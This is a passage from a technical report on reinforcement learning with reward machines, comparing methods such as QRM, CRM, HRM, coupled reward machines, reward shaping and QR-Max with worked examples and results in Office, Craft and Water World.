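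The saving in this example comes from repeating subtasks, not from letting them run in any order. A machine that calls n different subtasks in any order still has to store which ones are finished, and that takes 2ⁿ states. The tasks in the experiments never have more than two subtasks at the same level that can be done in any order, so they do not test this growth.

A called machine must also finish before another can start, so subtasks can't be interleaved. The original Water World task 4 combines "red then green" with "blue then cyan", and touching red, blue, green and cyan in that order completes it. In the hierarchical version, the early blue has no effect because the agent is still in the middle of the red–green machine. A single machine for the hierarchical version needs eight states, compared with nine for the original.

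Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested hierarchies in their own versions of Craft World and Water World. In Craft World, the agent moves forward or turns 90 degrees, and the 13 tasks include making a book, a map and a cake. Each grid is either an open 7 by 7 square or a 13 by 13 square divided into four rooms, with or without lava that the agent must avoid. Water World has two balls of each of the six colours, and one variant adds two balls of a seventh colour that the agent must avoid. Each experiment had five runs, with ten random layouts per run.

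With handwritten machines, the hierarchy made little difference on the simplest of the three highlighted tasks, a bucket of milk. In the four rooms with lava, the agent learned the two harder tasks, a cake and a combined book and quill, faster with a hierarchy. The advantage was smaller without lava and in Water World, where balls often drift close to the agent and rewards are easier to find.

The difference was larger when a program had to construct the machines from traces. For the bucket of milk, their program took 1.5 seconds to build the hierarchical machine and 3.2 seconds to build a single one. The 1.5 seconds leaves out the 0.9 seconds already spent on the empty bucket, so the real gap is smaller. Three other programs took between 17 and 348 seconds to build a single machine. Building a hierarchy for the book took about three minutes, and no program could build a useful single machine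 for it. In Water World, the two interleaved triples became a task with two triples in either order, and its hierarchy took 15 seconds to build. The programs that tried to build a single machine ran out of time.

The designers supplied part of the structure in these tests by choosing tasks that build on each other, specifying how many levels each one needed, and having the agent master the simpler tasks first. The results show that a program can quickly find the order within each level once someone has arranged the levels.

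### Coupled reward machines

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the growth caused by unordered subtasks. Its main example is a delivery task on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent must bring every box to a station, one at a time, in any order.

The user describes the task with a small machine that only counts the boxes left. The agent cannot learn well from this machine because one state covers many different situations. A program therefore expands it into an ordinary reward machine, but this creates duplicate states. With two boxes, for example, two states both mean "carry the last box to the station", one for each order of collection. Levina and colleagues label each state with the remaining subtasks, the current objective and the distance from the start of the machine, then merge states whose labels match. They call the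 result an agenda reward machine. With eight boxes, a machine with separate states for every order would need 178,881 states before the finish, and merging those with the same remaining work reduces this to 510.

A coupled reward machine splits the state "fetch any remaining box" into one state per box and treats the agent as being in all of them at once. Each of these states has a single objective, so the agent can learn one policy per objective and reuse it throughout the task. With eight boxes and a station, the agent needs nine policies, or 3,600 Q-values on this grid, compared with the 204,000 that the merged machine would need. Every step also helps the agent learn about all the boxes it still has to fetch.

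To choose the next box, the agent keeps a separate table with the fewest steps it has needed to finish from each machine state. In the two-box example, starting with box 2 takes 10 steps and starting with box 1 takes 12, so it starts with box 2. This table still grows exponentially with the number of boxes, but it holds only one number per machine state instead of one for every square and action. That is enough for deliveries, because every trip after the first begins at the station. In other tasks, the agent may enter the same machine state from different places, and one number is not enough if the best next subtask depends on where it is.

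In Water World, the way the agent touches one ball affects how quickly it can reach the next. Levina and colleagues therefore made the reward for each subtask depend on the length of the whole episode, and gave the full reward of 1 only when the episode matched the shortest so far. When they gave a reward of 1 for every subtask regardless of episode length, the agent settled on worse policies.

Levina and colleagues tested CoRM on tasks with 2 to 8 boxes, on coffee deliveries to 2 to 6 offices, and on touching 2 to 5 balls in any order without touching others. Each method had ten runs per task, limited to a million steps and 40 hours. CoRM learned fastest in all three worlds, followed by counterfactual experience, which reuses each step for many machine states, and then ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP. (They call this last method QRM, although Toro Icarte and colleagues use that name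 for their own 2018 method.) CoRM's running time grew roughly linearly with the number of subtasks, while the running time of counterfactual experience grew exponentially.

With more than five boxes, the unmerged machines ran out of memory. The merged machines are a fairer comparison, since much of the unmerged machines' size comes from duplicates, and CoRM was still faster than the merged ones. Part of CoRM's lead in the delivery task arises because boxes disappear once the agent collects them. Some of the reused steps would therefore be false, and counterfactual experience has to leave them out. CoRM also led in Office World, where offices and coffee machines stay in place, which suggests that having fewer policies helps too.

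### Three meanings of "learning subgoal order"

The phrase "learning subgoal order" can refer to obeying an order, using it to learn faster, or discovering it.

An agent obeys a given order if it completes the task using the machine or sketch it already has. The score of 0.77 for new sketches in Craft World measures this. CoRM's choice of the quickest order also counts as obeying a given order, because the machine already specifies which orders are acceptable and the agent only has to find the quickest.

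To show that an agent uses a given order to learn faster, an experiment must compare it with another agent that has the same information. If the other agent knows less about the task, a difference in learning speed could come from the extra information as well as the learning method. In Andreas and colleagues' experiments, the single policy for all tasks is a fair comparison in this respect because it also received the sketches, which the separate policies did not.

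An agent discovers the order if it has to work it out from events and rewards. Andreas and colleagues' agent worked out the order for the bed and the axe without a sketch, though it already had the subpolicies it needed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' program did so by building machines from traces. An agent that finds "iron, wood, factory" can make a bridge without learning that wood could have come first, whereas a correct reward machine contains both orders.

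## How learners use a machine they are given

An agent that has the reward machine does not need to discover the order of the subgoals, but it still has to learn which moves lead to each one. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed several methods for learning this and compared them with ordinary Q-learning. All the methods assume that the labelling function never outputs a wrong event. They are also model-free, meaning that the agent adjusts its Q-values directly from experience. A model-based method, such as Trapasso and colleagues' QR-Max, first estimates the transition probabilities.

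### Q-learning on the product MDP

On the product MDP, Q-learning keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for every pair (s, u) and action. After each step, the agent uses the machine to find the reward r and the next machine state u′, and then changes one entry:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

The bracketed term is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. If the step ends the episode, the term with γ drops out. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε (0.1 in the grid experiments) it picks one at random to keep exploring.

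Suppose that γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and every Q-value starts at 0. An agent carrying coffee steps down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4) and earns a reward of 1. Its Q-value for "down" at (4, 5) in u₁, the state for carrying coffee, rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it carries coffee from (4, 6) down to (4, 5), the Q-value for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Repeated updates raise the Q-values of earlier moves along the route, eventually including those the agent makes before it has coffee.

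Any other reinforcement learning method would also work on the product MDP. Q-learning uses the machine only to look up what happened in the agent's actual machine state, so the agent learns nothing about delivering coffee until it has carried some into the office.

### Updating every machine state at once

QRM, the method from the 2018 paper, keeps a separate table Q_u for each machine state u. After every step, it updates all the tables, as if the machine had been in each state in turn:

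Q_u(s, a) ← Q_u(s, a) + α · [ r_u + γ · maxₐ′ Q_u′(s′, a′) − Q_u(s, a) ]

Here r_u and u′ are the reward and next state that the machine gives when it reads the step's events in state u. When a step changes the machine's state, the update takes its future value from the table for the new state. For example, when the agent reaches coffee, the update to the "no coffee" table uses a value from the "carrying coffee" table.

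If the agent has several tasks, QRM keeps a table for every state of every machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues switch to the next task after each episode, and the agent chooses its actions from the table for its current task and machine state. The four Office World tasks have 20 machine states in total, so QRM makes 20 updates at each step.

They give the example of an agent on patrol that happens to enter the office. Suppose it is still looking for square A when it moves down from (4, 5), with the same settings as above and all Q-values at 0. The table shows five of the 20 updates to the Q-value of "down" at (4, 5).

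| Task and machine state | Effect of reading "office" | Reward | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol: nothing visited (the actual state) | no change | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee: no coffee yet | no change | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee: already has coffee | delivered | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5 |
| Coffee and mail: has only coffee | no change | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee and mail: has both | delivered | 1 | 0.5 |

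The value for the "already has mail" state of the mail task also rises to 0.5, and the other 14 entries stay at 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 in 2018, which would set the three values to 1 after one visit.

Ordinary Q-learning makes only the update in the first row, which leaves the value at 0. Entering the office does not advance the patrol, and the agent was not carrying coffee, so no delivery value changes. The two methods differ in the same way when coffee delivery is the only task. If the agent enters the office without coffee, Q-learning records only that it received no reward, while QRM also learns the last step of the route for delivering coffee. A QRM agent may therefore already know the way to the office when it first finds coffee.

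### When a step can stand in for another

These updates are valid only if the step would have had the same result in the other machine states. In Office World it would, because carrying coffee does not affect how the agent moves.

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study a case where this condition fails. Their agent treats a simulated patient on a 5 by 5 grid. At each step, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. After that, they improve with probability 0.75. A finite automaton records the visits, so its state affects what happens next as well as the reward. A step from before the switch would therefore mislead the agent about what happens after it. To avoid this, Corazza and colleagues use each step to update only the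 automaton states in which the environment behaves as it does in the current state. The delivery task described earlier needs a similar restriction because its boxes disappear.

A valid update can also be useless if Craft World's state includes the inventory, so the choice to include it affects more than table size. Suppose the state includes the inventory and the agent uses the factory while carrying nothing. QRM then updates the bridge task's "has iron and wood" state for an empty inventory. That combination never occurs, because an agent with both materials has them in its inventory. With a table, the agent would learn nothing from this update about using the factory when it has the materials. If the state is only the agent's position, the same update would teach it this.

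### The convergence theorem

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular QRM converges to an optimal policy for every reward machine on its list, as the number and length of the episodes go to infinity. The proof, in the supplement by Toro Icarte and colleagues, reduces QRM to ordinary Q-learning:

1. Take any machine state u and any real step from s to s′ under action a. In the product MDP, an agent at (s, u) that took action a would reach s′ with the same probability, p(s′ | s, a).
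2. The machine's rules then fix the next machine state and the reward. The relabelled step is therefore a genuine sample from the product MDP, and QRM's update is the one that Q-learning would make from it.
3. Q-learning is off-policy, which means that it can learn the best policy from actions chosen in some other way. It converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and random exploration ensures this.

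Where actions can slip, the learning rate also has to shrink over time, but not too fast. In the patient task, Corazza and colleagues use a rate of 100/(99 + n) for an entry's nth update, so the rate starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 by the 101st update.

The theorem gives no limit on how many steps learning will take, but its proof suggests why QRM should need fewer than Q-learning. In the coffee task, Q-learning has to try the four actions in up to 432 combinations of square and machine state. QRM has to try them on only 108 squares, because each attempt updates all four machine states.

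### Counterfactual experience and neural networks

In their 2022 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues recast the same idea as counterfactual experience (CRM). After each real step, the agent generates one experience for every machine state u:

⟨s, u, a, r_u, s′, u′⟩

It then passes all of these to an off-policy learner, which treats them as real experience. For tabular Q-learning, this takes two extra lines of code. The learner has one table Q(s, u, a) where QRM has several tables Q_u(s, a), but the entries and updates are identical, so the two methods are equivalent in Office World and Craft World.

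QRM and CRM differ in Water World, where a neural network has to replace the table of Q-values. Toro Icarte and colleagues use versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-value of each action from the numbers describing the state. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from it. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, so Water World's task 7 would need up to 27 networks. CRM trains one network that receives the machine state as an extra input. What the network learns about steering in one machine state can then be used in the others, but training on one state can also disturb the estimates for another.

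With either method, the agent loses its guarantee when it uses a neural network instead of a table. Updating a network changes weights that affect many states at once, whereas updating a table changes only one entry, and DQN can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited experience. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues worried that training a network on steps from a different task might make learning unstable, but they saw no sign of this in Water World.

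CRM matched QRM's performance in Water World only with a much larger network, which had three layers of 1,024 units, while each QRM network had six layers of 64. The CRM network had about 2.1 million weights between hidden layers, compared with about 20,000 in each QRM network. But CRM is much easier to combine with other methods. Toro Icarte and colleagues used it to control a simulated running robot, whose actions are continuous forces on its joints. They left QRM out of that experiment because it was unclear how to combine QRM with the learning method they used.

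Later researchers have extended the relabelling. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Each recorded attempt yields two artificial ones for every state of the automaton. *About Time* (2025) deals with tasks with time limits, and also relabels clock readings and delays. This led to higher returns and faster completion in its taxi and frozen-lake tests.

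Relabelling can only reuse events that happen. In one robot task, the agent has to run past a line of markers, B to F, and gets its reward at F. An agent that cannot yet run as far as B never reaches F, so relabelling gives it no early rewards to learn from. CRM helped a little on this task but was unreliable.

### One policy for each transition

Option-based learning (HRM) divides the task into smaller ones. An option consists of a policy, the states in which it can start, and a condition for stopping. HRM creates one option for each pair of connected machine states. The option "u to v" can start when the machine is in u, and it stops when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. A higher-level policy chooses which option to run next.

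This gives nine options when the task is to deliver coffee and mail and there is no decoration rule. Five move the machine forward: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and going to the office. The other four keep the machine in the same state. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out options that stay in the same state or break decorations, since neither kind could help.

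Each option has its own Q-values and its own reward, r_uv. This is the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus if the step moves the machine from u to v, and a possible penalty if it moves the machine anywhere else. In the grid experiments, the bonus was 1 and the penalty 0. The update is

Q_uv(s, a) ← Q_uv(s, a) + α · [ r_uv + γ · maxₐ′ Q_uv(s′, a′) − Q_uv(s, a) ]

The term with γ drops out when the machine leaves u, because the option has ended. As in QRM, every step updates all the options, including those the agent is not using.

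The higher policy learns only when an option ends. If the option "u to v" took k steps and collected a discounted reward of R, the update is

Q(s, u, v) ← Q(s, u, v) + α · [ R + γᵏ · max_w Q(s′, u′, w) − Q(s, u, v) ]

where s is the state in which the option began, and w ranges over the options available in u′.

HRM can learn quickly because the bonuses arrive early. For example, the option for fetching coffee receives its bonus as soon as the agent reaches the coffee. In QRM, by contrast, the "no coffee" table stays uninformative until the agent has also learned something about reaching the office.

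### The nearest coffee machine

The bonus also causes HRM's main weakness. Suppose one coffee machine is 4 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, while another is 6 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two choices compare as follows.

| Coffee machine | Value of the bonus for coffee | Length of whole trip | Value of the delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
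| Nearer | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 14 steps | 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25 |
| Farther | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 10 steps | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 |

The option for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearer machine because that gives it more reward, even though the other machine is closer to the office. The higher policy cannot correct this because "fetch coffee" is the only useful option at that point, and more training does not help. QRM avoids the problem because its value for reaching a coffee machine includes the value of continuing from that square, which is higher at the machine closer to the office.

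*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from one case in its version of Craft World. The agent must visit objects of types a, b and c in order, and the map has two of each. The table gives the total distance from the start.

| Route | To a | To a, then b | To a, b, then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the upper a | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| Through the lower a | 21 | 26 | 32 |

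The HRM agents chose the upper a, which saved one step at first but added eight by the end. The number of extra steps grew with each subgoal.

A designer could fix the coffee example by giving each coffee machine its own event and "carrying coffee" state. HRM would then have an option for each machine, and the higher policy could learn to choose the better one. This fix works less well when the way the agent arrives also matters. In another of Toro Icarte and colleagues' robot tasks, the robot runs back and forth between two points. With HRM, it reaches each point at full speed and overshoots. With CRM, it learns to slow down before the turn and completes about nine laps per episode, compared with six for HRM.

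In both the coffee and the running tasks, the agents are given the correct order of subgoals and follow it. The order does not determine which coffee machine to use or how fast to be moving on arrival, and these choices affect how long the next subgoal takes. HRM should lose no efficiency on Office World's patrol task, because each subgoal is a single square and the agent has no momentum, so taking the shortest route to each subgoal gives the shortest route overall. Water World is more like the running task because its agent has momentum.

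Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) make HRM's limits precise in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*. They prove that option-based Q-learning with a reward machine converges to the best policy that the given options allow. Whether that policy is also the best overall depends on the options, not the learning algorithm. They use average reward per step instead of discounted return, and show that the expected squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds of updates.

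Committing to an option can also hurt performance. Suppose the agent sets out for coffee, slips, and ends up next to the mail. Collecting the mail first might now be better, but an HRM agent continues towards the coffee because it chooses a new option only when the current one ends. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) distinguish the loss from being unable to interrupt a subtask from the loss caused by what the subtask's policy learned to do. In their experiments, reducing each loss gave a separate improvement. Interruption alone would not help when the agent has no better option to switch to.

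### Shaping the reward

Reward shaping adds rewards along the way and leaves the learning method unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state x a potential Φ(x), a number, and each step from x to x′ earns an extra γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen, and find the value v(u) of each state. In the coffee task, v is 1 when the agent has coffee, because the next event could be the delivery, and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 when it doesn't. The potential Φ is the negative of this value, so it is −1 with coffee and −0.9 without. Φ is 0 in terminal states, including the one for a broken decoration, which ends the episode in this version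 of the task.

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee, no event | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Carrying coffee, no event | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breaks a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Delivers coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

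These rewards look alarming. The agent earns more by waiting than by picking up coffee, and it gets a large bonus for breaking a decoration. But the best policy is still the same, because the extra rewards always add up to the same total. When we discount and add them over an episode, each potential cancels with the one before it, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. That is 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9, whatever the agent does:

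- Breaking a decoration on the first step earns 0.9.
- Waiting forever earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.
- The four-step delivery from the start of this report earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.629. This is the original 0.729 plus 0.9.

The cancellation works only if all terminal states have the same potential, so a designer cannot remove the bonus for breaking decorations by giving that ending a lower potential.

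The extra rewards can speed up learning even though they cancel out. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts with the potential added to its Q-values. In their 2022 grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started all Q-values at 2, which encourages exploration because untried actions look good. In the coffee task, adding shaping is therefore equivalent to starting at 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 without coffee and at 2 − 1 = 1 with it. The true values are at most 0.9 and 1, so the agent has much less overestimation to correct. This probably explains much of the benefit and suggests that it depends on the starting values. From a start of 0, shaping would be equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1, and breaking a decoration would look attractive until the agent found something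 better.

### Rewarding distance

The potentials above depend only on the machine's state. A step towards the coffee and a step away from it both earn 0.09, so shaping doesn't guide the agent within a stage. Levina and colleagues proposed numeric reward machines, which give a denser signal based on the distance to the next subgoal. They tested two kinds on a 41 by 41 Craft World grid with no obstacles inside its outer walls. A "numeric–Boolean" machine gives a small reward r for every step that brings the agent closer, and a larger reward R for arriving. A "numeric" machine gives −d after every step, where d is the remaining distance, and 0 on arrival. Agents generally learned faster with either kind than with ordinary machines and automated shaping.

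Neither kind has the form γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), so the guarantee from potentials doesn't apply. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy, unless we know more about the MDP. Levina and colleagues found that the rewards must be chosen carefully. Suppose two targets are in corners of the map, placed so that every move brings the agent closer to one of them. Wandering forever is then worth r / (1 − γ), so the agent should head for a target only if r is less than R(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1. With a single target it is about 0.21, because an agent that goes back and forth earns r on only half of its steps.

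With the numeric machine, agents find the shortest path to a single target, but they settled on worse policies when they had to reach two or three targets in sequence. Levina and colleagues leave the reason for future work. A likely reason is that reaching the first target makes the penalty larger, because d then becomes the distance to the second. Suppose the agent is next to a, and b is 10 steps beyond it. If the agent steps back and forth beside a forever, its discounted penalties add up to about 15. If it visits a and goes on to b, they add up to about 31, so it does better by never reaching a. This would also explain why the agents found the shortest paths once Levina and colleagues raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two targets and 100,000 for three.

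## How quickly the tasks were solved

To compare learning speeds, researchers use one standard for counting a task as solved in the two grid worlds and a looser one in Water World.

### What counts as solved

In Office World and Craft World, an agent has solved a task when its policy does as well as the optimal one. Toro Icarte and colleagues computed the optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly applies Bellman's equation to every state of the product MDP until the values stop changing.

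Water World has too many states for value iteration, so nobody knows the best possible score. In the 2022 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave a score of 1 to the run with the highest average reward, whichever method produced it, and scaled the other runs relative to it. The best run would therefore have scored 1 even if every method had learned badly.

The 2018 and 2022 papers also use different metrics. The 2018 metric is normalised discounted reward, which is the agent's discounted reward divided by the largest one possible. The 2022 metric is average reward per step, again divided by the best value. When a task gives a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before, both depend only on the number of steps. If the best policy takes n steps and the agent takes k more, the scores are:

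- normalised discounted reward: γᵏ
- average reward per step: n / (n + k)

Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that has settled on a 104-step route for a task that can be done in 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent scores 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 on the first metric and 100/104 ≈ 0.96 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.8, the first score drops to 0.41, although the route is the same. This is why they changed metrics. The table adds two more cases with a discount factor of 0.9.

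| Case | Best route | Agent's route | Normalised discounted reward | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task | 100 | 104 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Short task, same delay | 10 | 14 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Coffee from the nearest square | 13 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The last row comes from Office World. The slides *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (McIlraith, 2021) give step counts for the coffee task. The best route takes 10 steps to a coffee square and 3 more to the office. An option-based learner goes to a coffee square only 7 steps away, but then needs 18 more steps to reach the office.

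Both papers average the scores over all the tasks in a world, which can hide a result like this. If the agent took the 25-step route for coffee and did the other three Office World tasks perfectly, it would average 0.82 on the first metric and 0.88 on the second. An average of 0.5 on the second metric could mean that the agent does half the tasks perfectly and never finishes the others, or that it takes twice as long as necessary on all of them.

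### The 2018 experiments

In 2018, the agents had to learn all the tasks in a world during the same run.

| World | Tasks | Maps and runs | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office World | 4 | 1 map, 30 runs | 50,000 |
| Craft World | 10 | 10 maps, 3 runs on each | 1 million |
| Water World | 10 | 10 maps | 2 million |

Toro Icarte and colleagues paused learning every 100 steps in the grids and every 1,000 steps in Water World to test the current policy on every task. They compared QRM, which updates the values for every machine state after each step, with three other methods. The first was ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, which learned each task separately. The second was an option-based method with one option per event, such as "go to A". The third added a filter to the second, using the reward machine to remove options that were useless at that moment. At the start of the patrol,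 for example, the filter leaves only "go to A".

In Office World, QRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks. Both option-based methods converged to worse policies, and Q-learning did not find the optimal policies within the 50,000 steps. QRM also did best in Craft World, where the option-based methods again converged to worse policies. In Water World, where the methods used neural networks instead of tables, QRM clearly outperformed the other three. Toro Icarte and colleagues published these results as learning curves, without a table of step counts.

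Q-learning was at a disadvantage because it made far fewer updates than QRM. With 20 machine states across the four Office World tasks, the complete tables have up to 108 × 20 × 4 = 8,640 Q-values. In 50,000 steps, Q-learning makes 50,000 updates, or about 6 per Q-value, while QRM makes a million, or about 116 per Q-value.

In the grids, QRM was bound to overtake the option-based methods eventually, because it converges to the optimal policy and they may not. The grid experiments showed that QRM also learned about as fast as those methods. The Water World result was harder to predict, because QRM has no such guarantee with neural networks.

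### The 2022 rerun

For the journal version, Toro Icarte and colleagues repeated the experiments with 60 runs in Office World, 6 on each of ten Craft World maps, and 2 on each of ten Water World maps. They tested CRM, which is equivalent to QRM in the grid environments. They also replaced the hand-picked options used in 2018 with HRM, which derives its options from the reward machine automatically.

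Some readers got the impression from the 2018 experiments that QRM works only when an agent has several tasks to learn, so Toro Icarte and colleagues added single-task runs. The tasks were delivering both coffee and mail in Office World and the strict red–green–blue sequence in Water World.

CRM again learned all four Office World tasks optimally, well ahead of Q-learning. With one task, CRM still did best, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller, as expected, because the agent has fewer machine states to update at each step. The lead was much larger in Craft World, where rewards are rarer and Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone "hopeless". CRM also ended with the best policies in Water World, with ten tasks and with one.

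In the 2018 experiments, the option-based approach learned at about the same rate as QRM. The main change in 2022 was that HRM, which takes this approach, usually learned faster than CRM at first but levelled off at a worse policy. A designer who has time for only a short training run might therefore prefer HRM. HRM also did best when the simulated robot had to run past a line of markers. The robot reached the last marker in fewer than 90 steps with HRM, but took 120 in some runs with CRM.

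Reward shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grids, but it slowed HRM there and made every method worse on the ten Water World tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why shaping slows HRM. One possible cause is that an option ends before the extra rewards have cancelled out. In the coffee task, the extra rewards for wandering forever without coffee add up to 0.9. If the options receive these rewards too, fetching coffee on the tenth step has a value of about 0.94, hardly more than wandering. Without shaping, fetching coffee has a value of 0.39 and wandering has a value of 0, a gap ten times as large.

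### Steps and computing time

These comparisons count steps in the environment, but a step of CRM or HRM takes more computation than a step of Q-learning because it updates more values. The table gives the average time per run in the 2022 experiments. The baseline is ordinary learning on the product MDP.

| World | Tasks | Baseline | CRM | HRM | CRM ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office World | one | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds | 4.8 |
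| Office World | four | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 11 |
| Craft World | one | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 7 |
| Craft World | ten | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes | 38 |
| Water World | one | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.1 |
| Water World | ten | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours | 7.5 |

In the grid worlds, the last column is close to the number of machine states that CRM has to update. Not counting terminal states, the smallest machines have 4 states for the single Office World task, 12 for all four Office World tasks, and 42 for the ten Craft World tasks. The machines for the ten Water World tasks have 77, but CRM takes only 7.5 times as long there because a graphics processor can handle many samples at once.

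Whether CRM's extra computing is worthwhile depends on how long a step takes. In a fast simulator, Q-learning could take about 38 times as many steps as CRM in the same time on the ten Craft World tasks, so a comparison by steps alone overstates CRM's advantage. On a physical robot that needs one second per step, 50,000 steps would take about 14 hours, so CRM's extra half minute of computing in Office World would hardly matter.

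More steps also don't always help a method that rarely finds a reward. In the task where a simulated robot runs back and forth between two points, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the baseline for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and its policy was still no better than random.

### Learning the environment once

QRM and CRM reuse each step to update many Q-values, but they never store what they have learned about the environment itself. QR-Max, the model-based method of Trapasso and colleagues, does store it. It builds on an older method called R-Max, which works as follows on the product MDP:

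1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state.
2. Until a count reaches a threshold m, the agent assumes that the action leads to the largest possible reward at every step from then on. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.
3. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, so it seeks out actions it has not tried often enough.
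4. When a count reaches m, the agent estimates the action's transition probabilities from its records and runs value iteration again.

R-Max treats "on square (4, 5) without coffee" and "on square (4, 5) with coffee" as unrelated states, so it has to learn the chance of slipping separately for each, even though coffee doesn't affect how the agent moves.

QR-Max avoids this by keeping two sets of counts. One records how often the agent has tried each action on each square, whatever the state of the machine. The other records how often the agent has entered each square in each machine state. QR-Max uses this second set to work out the machine's rules from the states the agent observes.

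Trapasso and colleagues compare how many observations the two methods may need, writing Q for the set of machine states:

- QR-Max: |S||A|m_E + |S||Q|m_Q
- R-Max: |S||Q||A|m

The threshold for the environment, m_E, is set to 39. The threshold for the machine, m_Q, can be 1 because the machine always responds the same way to the same events.

On a 15 by 15 map with four actions and eight machine states, QR-Max needs 225 × 4 × 39 + 225 × 8 × 1 = 36,900 observations. With the same threshold of 39, R-Max needs 225 × 8 × 4 × 39 = 280,800, or 7.6 times as many. In practice, on the longest task for a map this size, QR-Max took 159,597 steps and R-Max took 1,581,301, a ratio of about 10, which is not far from the predicted one. Both numbers are higher than calculated, probably because the agent has to cross familiar squares to reach unfamiliar ones.

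QR-Max also comes with a proof that, with high probability, its policy is close to optimal on all but a limited number of steps. This limit grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the proof uses thresholds far higher than 39. For the original map with rewards between 0 and 1, an allowed error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for estimating rewards requires about 12.5 million tries of every action on every square. The proof therefore does not cover the settings used in the experiments, and the evidence for QR-Max's speed comes from the measurements.

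### Step counts for QR-Max and its rivals

Trapasso and colleagues tested QR-Max and a variant, QR-MaxRM, on their slippery versions of Office World. QR-MaxRM is given the machine's rules and uses them to relabel each step, as QRM does. The table gives the mean number of steps each method took to match the optimal policy over ten runs. The long task is the patrol followed by delivering coffee and mail.

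| Method | Knows the machine's rules | Long task, 12 × 9 map | Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-MaxRM | yes | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| QR-Max | no | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QRM | yes | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
| R-Max | no | 272,080 | 82,000 |

On the long task, QR-Max needed about a ninth as many steps as QRM, although QRM had more information. Trapasso and colleagues also tested three versions of UCBVI, a model-based method that favours rarely tried actions. The fastest version took 250,800 steps on the long task and the slowest took 1.32 million.

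To decide when a method had matched the optimal policy, Trapasso and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 episodes and compared the discounted returns with a statistical test. Training stopped once the test found no significant difference. If the policies break even a few decorations, this test could fail to detect a large difference in how often they finish the task. The optimal policy takes about 78 steps on average for the long task, and a reward of 1 after 78 steps adds only 0.0003 to the discounted return, while breaking a decoration on the twentieth step lowers it by 13.5. However, Trapasso and colleagues report that ranking the methods by success rate gives the same order.

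The best route in the maze takes 57 steps, so discounting reduces the better coffee's reward of 1,000 to about 2.7 at the start. The ordinary coffee is worth less than 1 at that point. QRM found the nearer machine, which makes the ordinary coffee, and kept returning to it for millions of steps.

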